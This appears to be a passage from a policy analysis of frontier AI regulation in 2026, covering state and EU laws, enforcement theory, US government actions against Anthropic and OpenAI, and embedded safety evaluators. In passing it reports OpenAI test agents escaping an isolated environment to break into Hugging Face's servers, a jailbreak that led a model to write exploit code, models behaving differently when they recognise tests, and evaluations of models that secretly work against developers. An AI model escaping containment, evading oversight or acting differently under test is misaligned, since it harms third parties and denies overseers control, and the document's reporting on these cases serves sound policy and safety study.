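| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine for a first violation | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training | $1m | $10m | $1m |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers of models that cost over $100m to train | Developers with over $500m in revenue | Developers that spent over $100m on computing for training | Developers with over $500m in revenue |

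SB 1047 would also have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, the maximum fine for a first violation would have been $20 million, 20 times the limit under SB 53. But the state could have imposed that fine only if the violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

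Large parts of the technology industry fought SB 1047 as hard as they could, according to the AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*, a paper critical of the industry. Anthropic, which did not ask for the bill's defeat, had the clearest influence. In July 2024 it asked legislators to drop a proposed new agency and to limit the state's power to punish developers before any harm occurred. The next month legislators removed the agency and narrowed that power, and Wiener said publicly that the changes included proposals from Anthropic.

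This evidence is much stronger than timing alone, because the bill's author confirmed the cause. People disagree about whether the public was worse off as a result. The state could still have gone to court to stop a dangerous practice, and a new agency might have written bad rules. But a fine imposed after a catastrophe doesn't help the people who died in it, and a developer facing bankruptcy might not be able to pay.

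Newsom vetoed the amended bill that September. He objected in his veto message that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" about smaller ones. That objection does little to explain the later SB 53, which also covers only the largest models but drops the release ban that companies had opposed.

Besides companies, opponents of SB 1047 included several Democratic members of Congress, among them Nancy Pelosi, and academics who worried about its effects on open-weight models. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, all of which SB 53 contains. Their advice is probably the best alternative to company influence as an explanation for the new law's form.

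It doesn't explain everything, because the experts also favoured outside assessments of AI risk. A July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement in September. OpenAI had meanwhile asked California to treat companies that followed the EU's code of practice or made safety agreements with the federal government as complying with state rules. The final law was narrower, allowing only some federal incident-reporting rules to substitute for California's.

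Industry influence clearly changed SB 1047, and it probably contributed to the veto and to the milder law that followed, SB 53. Calling SB 53 a captured law also requires arguing that California could have passed a stronger one. The governor had already vetoed one strict bill and might have vetoed another, which would have left the state with no frontier AI law.

### What changed in New York?

According to Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*, the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to ensure that their models did not create an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of losses above $1 billion. Technology companies and investors complained that states were creating conflicting rules. Governor Hochul's amendments replaced much of the bill with wording from California law, removed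 the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fine for a first violation by 90%.

Hochul's complaint that the original bill lacked specificity could explain why the release ban was dropped, since "unreasonable risk" is vague and developers might have had to wait for a court to define it. A wish to match California explains both that change and the lower fine, which the complaint can't explain because $10 million is as specific as $1 million.

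Some amendments made the law stricter. The legislature's version covered harms to at least 100 people, while the final one covers harms to more than 50. The amendments also created the state's new oversight office. Companies that just wanted the weakest law are unlikely to have asked for a new regulator, so the final text looks more like a compromise between Hochul and the legislature than a list of industry requests.

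Pressure from Washington is another possible cause. In December 2025, shortly before Hochul signed the bill, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. His officials later pressed Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon AI safety bills, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Hochul, a Democrat, had less reason to obey than those legislators, but she may have thought a law close to California's would be easier to defend.

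New York's copying from California makes it harder to tell how much influence industry had in New York. AI companies had already negotiated over California's text, so any concession they won there could pass to New York without further lobbying. An industry that influences the first state's law may also get much of what it wants in other states that copy it.

### How far did the EU retreat?

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act contained no specific duties for general-purpose models. In 2022, OpenAI told EU officials that systems such as its GPT-3 model were not high-risk in themselves. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament proposed binding duties for general-purpose models. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead, which would have suited the French developer Mistral.

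Industry lost the main argument when the final Act imposed binding duties on general-purpose models, though the Act reduced those duties for many open-source ones. Some experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said companies had pushed for a broad open-source exemption and a higher computing threshold, so that fewer models would count as advanced.

Mistral's influence is hard to separate from the French government's own aims. France wanted a national AI company that could compete with American ones, and Mistral wanted lighter rules for the same purpose. The government might have taken the same position even if Cédric O had never joined the company. Internal government documents from before the lobbying began could help settle the question.

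The Act left many details to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted with comments from companies, academics and civil society groups. Birhane and colleagues say that successive drafts diluted the code until protections for human rights became optional. The final version, from July 2025, requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also consider whether their models pose other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have more freedom to conclude that their models do not.

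The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights, so critics can argue that the code falls short of the law's declared purpose. But evaluators had better tests for cyberattacks than for effects on rights. The code was also voluntary, which gave its drafters a reason to bargain with companies that could refuse to sign, and Meta refused even the final version. The code kept a requirement, with some exceptions, for independent outside testing, which neither California nor New York requires.

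In July 2025 the heads of dozens of European firms, including Airbus and Mistral, called for a two-year pause in applying the EU AI Act's main duties. That November the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that would postpone rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, by up to 16 months. The proposal would not postpone the main duties on general-purpose models, which had taken effect in August, so frontier developers would gain much less from the delay than companies that use AI to screen job applicants.

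European governments were also unprepared. By early 2025, only 3 of the 27 member states had designated both of the national authorities they needed, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which adds that American pressure for deregulation influenced the EU's priorities. The technical standards for companies were late as well. The Commission might still have postponed the high-risk rules even without lobbying, though it would have had less reason to if governments and standards bodies had finished their work on time.

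## Are governments and frontier developers partners or opponents?

Governments and frontier developers are partners in some dealings and opponents in others, sometimes within the same week. On 25 September 2026, a US appeals court let the Defense Department keep excluding Anthropic's products from its work. Four days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a safety accord with President Trump at the White House. Research on how regulators enforce rules helps explain why two parties might threaten each other while cooperating.

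### Why would a company obey a lenient regulator?

*Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (Scholz, 1984) models enforcement as a repeated game between an agency and a company. In each round, the agency chooses flexible or strict enforcement, and the company chooses to comply or evade. A flexible agency overlooks trivial violations and accepts a cheaper method if it works as well as the one the law requires. A strict agency enforces every rule to the letter.

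Scholz drew on two air-pollution cases in California. In one district, the agency let a company change its production process instead of installing the scrubber (a pollution filter) that the law required. Emissions fell further and the company spent much less. In another district, a company and the agency fought expensive legal battles over a similar rule. The company finally installed the smallest scrubber it legally could and ran it at minimal efficiency.

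Cooperation suited both sides better than fighting, but each could do better still by exploiting the other. A company might mislead a flexible agency about its emissions. An agency might wait until a company had paid for its own improvements and then demand the scrubber as well. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma and often illustrate it with these payoffs:

| | Company complies | Company evades |
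|---|---|---|
| Agency is flexible | 3 each | Company 5, agency 0 |
| Agency is strict | Company 0, agency 5 | 1 each |

In a single round, the company does better by evading, whether the agency is lenient (5 instead of 3) or strict (1 instead of 0). The agency likewise does better by being strict, whatever the company does. Both end up with 1, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

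Repetition can change this, because a company that evades today may face a strict agency tomorrow. Suppose the agency is flexible until it detects evasion and then becomes strict for good. Evading once gains the company 2 points now. If the agency notices, the company loses 2 points in every later round, since it gets 1 instead of 3. Let p be the chance of detection, and let w be the weight the company gives to the next round compared with the current one. Losing 2 points in every later round is then worth 2w/(1 − w) today, so the company does at least as well by complying when:

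p × 2w/(1 − w) ≥ 2

This simplifies to:

w ≥ 1/(1 + p)

| Chance of detection (p) | Weight the company must give to the next round (w) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.67 |
| 25% | 0.80 |
| 5% | 0.95 |

If detection is certain, the company complies as long as it values the next round at least half as much as this one. If the agency catches only one evasion in four, the company has to value the next round at least 80% as much. Scholz's own estimates for the pollution cases give the same thresholds, with evasion saving the company $1 million a year and a legal battle costing it $1 million a year more than cooperation would.

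The speed of AI development can raise or lower w, the weight a developer gives to future rounds. Developers release models every few months, so officials who feel cheated can soon obstruct another release. But a developer that expects this year's leader to win the whole market may care little about next year. Detecting cheating is probably the harder problem, because developers hold so much of the evidence.

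The agency is also tempted to turn strict on a company that cooperates. The company will nearly always notice, so for the agency p is close to 1, and giving the future a weight of about 0.5 is enough to keep it cooperating. Some officials won't give the future that much weight. Scholz notes that agencies under public pressure after a catastrophe are likely to crack down on every company, including those that cooperated.

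Ending cooperation for good is also a severe response if the agency can be mistaken, because a single false alarm would lead to permanent conflict. Scholz argued that an agency must be both vengeful and forgiving, punishing evasion but becoming flexible again once the company complies.

### The enforcement pyramid

*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) turned this advice into a design for agencies. Its "enforcement pyramid" ranks a regulator's responses, which become more severe and less frequent towards the top. The regulator starts with persuasion and moves up through warnings and fines to revoking a licence only when milder steps fail. It moves back down when the company improves. Ayres and Braithwaite predicted that the more severe the penalty at the top, the less often a regulator would need to use it.

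Intermediate penalties matter because a threat has to be believable. If an agency can only punish a business by closing it, the agency will hesitate to do so over a small violation, and the business will know that.

In 2026 the US federal government had mild and severe ways to regulate frontier AI developers but very little in between. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, could ask developers to submit models. The Commerce Department could also cut off access to a model almost overnight, as it did with an Anthropic model in June. But Congress had not given any agency a specific power to order repairs to an unsafe model or to impose a moderate fine for releasing one. The EU's AI Office comes closer to having a full range of powers, from requesting documents to imposing fines.

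Ayres and Braithwaite also proposed "enforced self-regulation", in which a company writes its own rules, a public authority approves them, and the state enforces them if the company does not. The California, New York and Illinois laws resemble this, because they penalise a developer for breaking its own safety plan. However, they do not require a public authority to approve the plan, so a developer can reduce its risk of penalties by promising less.

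Regular cooperation between an agency and a company can also lead to capture, as Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledged. They distinguished harmful forms of capture from some that benefit the public. The payoffs above show how both could occur. If a company persuades a strict agency to be flexible and then complies, each side's payoff rises from 1 to 3. If the company evades instead, it gets 5 and the agency gets 0. Both cases would begin with the same friendly meetings, but only the second would be capture under Wei and colleagues' definition, because the public loses only in that case.

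### What have developers let governments test?

Developers were slow to keep their early promises about voluntary testing. At the AI Safety Summit in Britain in November 2023, leading developers agreed that governments should be able to test their models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that most of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute pre-release access.

The agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the US institute in August 2024 led it and its British counterpart to jointly test an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then OpenAI's o1, before release. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The company got a free inspection, and the government learned how such attacks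 work.

By June 2026, testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards on Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The testers came from the US government, the UK institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff.

These arrangements also make governments depend on the companies they test. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to models and safeguards, staff to work beside the government's evaluators, and "a significant compute allocation" for testing and research. Public testers badly need all three. But an office that runs its tests on a developer's computers, with help from the developer's engineers, may find it awkward to publish a damaging result. None of this benefits an official personally, so a conflict-of-interest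 check would not detect it.

### When the government is the customer

Governments also buy AI from the companies they oversee. In July 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A large customer can press a company for changes that no regulator has the power to require.

Anthropic's dispute with the department was over the company's refusal to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. In February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security and designated it a "supply chain risk". The designation lets the department remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use Anthropic's products in their defence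 work.

The department relied on two legal powers, and courts have disagreed about them. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled against the government in one case. She found that officials had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising them, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

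On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one. The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it doing work the military considered authorised. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that the law concerns what a supplier does, not why. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover a contractor that enforces its restrictions openly and honestly.

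After the September decision, Lin's ruling remained in effect, and Anthropic could still sell to the rest of the federal government. The company said it was considering further review.

In this conflict, the developer wanted more limits on what its model could do than the government did, which reverses their usual roles. The designation did not enforce a safety rule against a careless company.

### How did the Commerce Department suspend two models?

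Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that it gave only to selected organisations for defending against cyberattacks. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

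The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a "jailbreak", a way to get round a model's safeguards. Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to Anthropic's models, so it too stood to lose from a suspension, although it also develops its own models and might have been trying to hurt a rival.

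Anthropic said the report contained nothing dangerous. In its own tests, every model it tried, including older and weaker ones, could produce the same exploit demonstration. The government gave no specific details of its concern in its letter, so most of the public technical evidence comes from the company that the order hurt.

The legal basis was also new, as the Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department cited two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets officials require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia.

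The department had also told companies, in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, and the bill would be unnecessary if the department already had that power. The order covered every foreign person in the world, although the second power concerns particular countries. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

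The two sides settled the matter within three weeks:

- On 26 June the department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again.
- By 30 June Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, and the department lifted the controls.
- On 1 July Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). He could have meant the filter or something much broader. Anthropic fixed the problem quickly, but that doesn't settle whether the problem justified the order.

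Two days before the order, Anthropic had asked for a government power to block dangerous models through a process set out in law, with technical evidence. It complied the same day but objected that the order had neither. That objection was consistent with its earlier request, though critics might call it hypocritical.

### A request that OpenAI could hardly refuse

On 25 June, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

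The White House's request that OpenAI limit its next model release had no binding legal basis. Trump's executive order of 2 June had invited developers to submit their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, but participation was voluntary and officials had not yet set up the process. *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026) reported that companies were confused about which agency was in charge.

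OpenAI agreed anyway. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), published the next day, OpenAI objected to this kind of process as a long-term default but called it "the strongest path to broader availability". CAISI then ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

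OpenAI's agreement fits the theory of the pyramid well. The government had just shut down the best model of OpenAI's main rival, so the company had good reason to fear the consequences of refusing a request. But a developer might also accept the same delay out of concern about cyberattacks, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did say that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea".

### What did the White House Accord commit anyone to?

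The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 is a one-page document. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it with Trump, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for his company. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company promises to:

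- monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and keep them from hacking other systems in unintended ways
- have an internal team check that this monitoring works
- work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- give an independent committee of its board the job of overseeing the results

The document sets no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out. The document says it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

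The Accord has the base of the pyramid but none of the upper steps. Both sides gained from it while giving up little. The president could announce action on safety without a new regulation, and the companies got his endorsement for controls they would design themselves.

A public promise of monitoring may still have some legal effect, because a company that makes one and then neglects the monitoring might face a claim that it misled the public. In November, California brought such a claim against OpenAI.

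### California takes OpenAI to court

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the July attack on Hugging Face. Agents OpenAI was testing had escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers. Bonta blames a company culture that puts growth ahead of safety. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports OpenAI's reply that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

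The state is suing under general California law, not SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, partly by making misleading statements about the safety of its testing. It also alleges that the testing is a public nuisance, meaning an activity that harms a community or a considerable number of people. No court has yet ruled on either claim.

Bonta wants a judge to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The state also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would come to $400,000, although a different count could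 produce a far larger sum. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter much more than the penalties.

The figure of 80 incidents came from OpenAI itself. If a regulator uses a company's own reports against it, the company and its competitors may report less, which would lower the chance of detection in Scholz's game. Never acting on reports would be no better, because a company could then admit to anything without consequence. Aviation regulators have often handled this by treating prompt, honest reports more leniently than hidden violations. Bonta used a subpoena in October, so California did not have to rely entirely on what OpenAI chose to share.

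In October 2025, the same attorney general, Bonta, had agreed not to oppose OpenAI's corporate restructuring in return for commitments that included safety oversight. At least eight other states had also sued OpenAI over harm they say ChatGPT caused to children and adults, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

| Action | Date | Legal basis | Latest status |
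|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department excludes Anthropic | February 2026 | Two powers to exclude risky suppliers | Appeals court upheld one designation; Lin's ruling against the other still stood |
| Commerce Department restricts Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 June 2026 | Export-control law | Department lifted the controls on 30 June |
| White House asks OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 | June 2026 | None | Public release on 9 July |
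| White House Accord | 29 September 2026 | None | Voluntary, with no penalties |
| California sues OpenAI | 16 November 2026 | Unfair-competition and public-nuisance law | No ruling on the allegations |

### Can a relationship be symbiotic and adversarial?

The relationship between governments and AI companies can be both symbiotic and adversarial, although people sometimes argue as if it had to be one or the other. It is symbiotic if each side needs the other, and adversarial if they want different things. Employers and trade unions, for example, need each other but still have disputes that lead to strikes.

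The US government relies on frontier developers for models to test, people who understand them and tools to defend its computer networks. Developers rely on the government to award contracts, permit exports and, since June 2026, not interfere with releases. They also benefit when a public body vouches for their products, because its opinion carries more weight than their own. Anthropic, for example, reported that CAISI's researchers agreed the company's safeguards were "extraordinarily strong".

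The June order shows that a government and a developer can be opponents and still need each other to end a dispute on good terms. The Commerce Department could take Anthropic's best model off the market, but only Anthropic could retrain the model's filters. Commerce's testing body then helped check the repair.

Conflict can strengthen cooperation, as one would expect from the pyramid. Anthropic offered the government more access after the order than before it, although some of what it promised was already under way. If a developer faced no threat, it could withdraw from voluntary testing whenever it disliked a result.

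Threats work this way only if a company that cooperates is treated better than one that doesn't. Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5 and received the order three days after release. For the company, this was the worst outcome in Scholz's table, in which a company complies and the agency is strict anyway. Officials could answer that Amazon's report was new evidence and that earlier cooperation doesn't make a model safe. They could be right on both points, but a rival deciding whether to submit its next model would still notice what happened to Anthropic.

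Scholz's game also assumes a single agency that remembers how a company behaved. But Anthropic was dealing with a Defense Department that wanted to exclude it, a Commerce Department that restricted its models and then worked with it, and several White House offices. OpenAI was cooperating with Washington while California investigated it. When offices act separately, good behaviour towards one gives a company little protection from the others, so it has less reason to behave well.

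### Favouritism as well as capture

When officials and companies bargain in private, a company may persuade officials to treat it leniently, which is the danger that theories of capture describe. Officials may also abuse their power by rewarding companies they like and punishing those that criticise them. In 1987, the legal scholar Fred McChesney described a related practice, "rent extraction", in which politicians threaten an industry with costs and collect political support for not imposing them.

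OpenAI and the government could have acted as both partners and opponents in the GPT-5.6 release. OpenAI sent the government a list of customers and received feedback on it, but the criteria were unclear, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*. The company did not name the customers. Early access to such a model is valuable because a bank with access can find and fix weaknesses in its software before a competitor can. Altman objected to "the government picking the customers", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*. There is no public evidence that officials favored friends, but outsiders could not have found out if they had.

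Brad Carson, who heads Public First, told Gold that the government's approach to Fable was "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless". Anthropic provided half the funding for the group's political arm, so Carson has an interest in the matter. The legal doubts described in Mondaq give his criticism some independent support.

There are ordinary reasons why the government gave Anthropic a binding order and OpenAI a polite request. Fable 5 was already on sale and officials had a specific report about it, while OpenAI had not yet launched GPT-5.6. The difference might look like favouritism, because Anthropic was suing the government, and OpenAI and officials considered GPT-5.6 about as capable as Mythos. But Anthropic got Fable 5 back on the market eight days before the public could use GPT-5.6.

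Judge Lin's ruling is much stronger evidence that officials punished a company for its views, because the government could defend itself in court. But the ruling concerns the Defense Department's designation, not the June order, so it can't establish the Commerce Department's motives.

Capture is more likely to come from the technical standards that grow out of this kind of bargaining. After the June dispute, Anthropic began drafting a scale of jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. One of its four criteria is how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do. The criterion is sensible, but the Amazon finding would have scored low on it, and the government would have had less reason to act. If officials adopt the scale, the companies will have helped decide when the state intervenes against them.

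To guard against capture, Ayres and Braithwaite propose "tripartism", which gives public-interest groups a place alongside the agency and the company. Braithwaite argues in *Responsive regulation* that without a third party, money will capture and corrupt regulation. In June 2026 no such group had a formal role in deciding when Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 could go on sale.

A lawsuit is more open, because the state has to make its accusations in public and the company can answer them before a judge. An attorney general can still show favouritism in choosing whom to sue. OpenAI's complaint that California singled it out would be more convincing if it emerged that other developers had comparable incidents and Bonta took no action against them.

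## Can outside evaluators be independent of the companies they check?

The White House Accord calls for independent evaluators but doesn't define "independent". Early testing of frontier models was not independent in any strong sense. When METR first tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, it worked under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found. METR later wrote in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that its work should not be considered an audit of either model.

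Developers have since given some evaluators much more access and more freedom to publish, but they still choose their evaluators and can stop inviting them.

### Why put evaluators inside a company?

An outside evaluator usually gets a nearly finished model shortly before its release. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, was supposed to have five business days to test OpenAI's Astra model under an agreement with the company but got four, according to KPBS's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). AEF-1, a standard SecureBio helped write, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

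Even with more days to test a finished model, an outside evaluator can't see how the company trained it, what went wrong during training or which stronger models the company already uses internally. Models are also getting better at recognising tests, and may behave differently when they recognise one.

An embedded evaluator works inside the company for longer and can look at these things directly. In Amodei's description, embedded evaluators check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks.

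METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, tried a small version of this at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. Each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. They found several flaws in OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the nonprofits could not independently disclose what it had redacted.

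On 12 September Amodei promised to give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic, and Altman made a matching pledge for OpenAI. Six days later the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, published an open letter that more than 100 people signed. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks developers to:

- choose evaluators that have no other significant business with them
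- embed several organisations with different kinds of expertise
- let evaluators speak directly to the board and publish their findings, with only limited redactions
- protect evaluators from retaliation, including the loss of funding
- give them the same access as senior employees who do similar work

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, seems to fail the first condition because it also works with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses. Anthropic announced the evaluation partnership in mid-September, and KPBS notes that neither company addressed the possible conflict in its press release.

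### What access did the evaluators get?

Anthropic came much closer to meeting its pledge in October, when it gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Their access roughly matches that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic is encouraging its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

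METR has rights at Anthropic that no other evaluator has. Anthropic is creating three tiers of access, and only METR is in the top tier. Evaluators in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier will see more and can publish without approval.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, and gave each a specific task. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes most of them:

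- Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) and assess the company's monitoring.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

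Apollo has published the most detail about its terms. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest candidates. The evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any other employee who approaches them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

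| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Four agreed claims about whether models subvert control |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | OpenAI approves the staff |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Material withheld for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
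| Publication | No company veto; METR can publicly dispute redactions | No redactions just because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo can explain their effect |
| Power to delay a release | None reported | None reported |

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of OpenAI's four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read its internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time.

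Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises OpenAI's choice of evaluators but says that the agreements do not meet Altman's pledge. Both judgements seem right. A narrow task can still produce a thorough investigation, and METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines. But an evaluator with an agreed list of questions and contacts may not be able to ask about something odd it notices in a different training run, as an employee could.

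The list of contacts matters because staff may know things that no test of the product would reveal, as they did at Boeing. An outside evaluator can learn these things only by reading internal messages or talking to staff.

### Who decides what the public learns?

Companies can also limit what an evaluator publishes after the evaluation ends. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

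Until recently, Anthropic had a complete veto over some of METR's work. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that the company could have blocked the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but reviewers who know a company can block their work may write more cautiously from the start.

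A report that METR published on 5 November shows how much redactions can matter. METR studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Anthropic arranged this study separately from its embedded evaluators.

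According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up too, which would make the risks worse.

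McCandlish's second reason is a good one if AI speeding up its own development is as dangerous as Anthropic says. But the same redactions would protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders can't tell which reason explains each missing passage. Someone else with access to the full report, such as a government testing body, would have to check.

The November report is weak evidence of whether METR would publish something that badly hurt Anthropic. The finding was awkward for a company whose chief executive wanted a slowdown, but it supported his argument for one. Investors considering Anthropic's planned share sale might also welcome fast progress. A finding that a nearly finished model was too dangerous to release would be a harder test.

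OpenAI has a different kind of control over what Apollo learns from conversations, which Apollo can't publish unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This protects OpenAI from the publication of office rumours, but it also gives the company a say over whether Apollo can publish things employees know but haven't written down.

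SecureBio's rules bar developers from redacting results to conceal unfavourable findings. But Anthropic places SecureBio in the tier of evaluators that need approval to publish anything. Unless SecureBio's contract limits the reasons for refusal, Anthropic could block a whole report to conceal findings that SecureBio's rules would not let it redact. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more rights after its current review.

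### METR's friends, donors and free tokens

The strongest criticism of embedded evaluators concerns METR, because both companies rely on it. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) says that it is not, and calls the comparison with bank supervisors a malicious lie.

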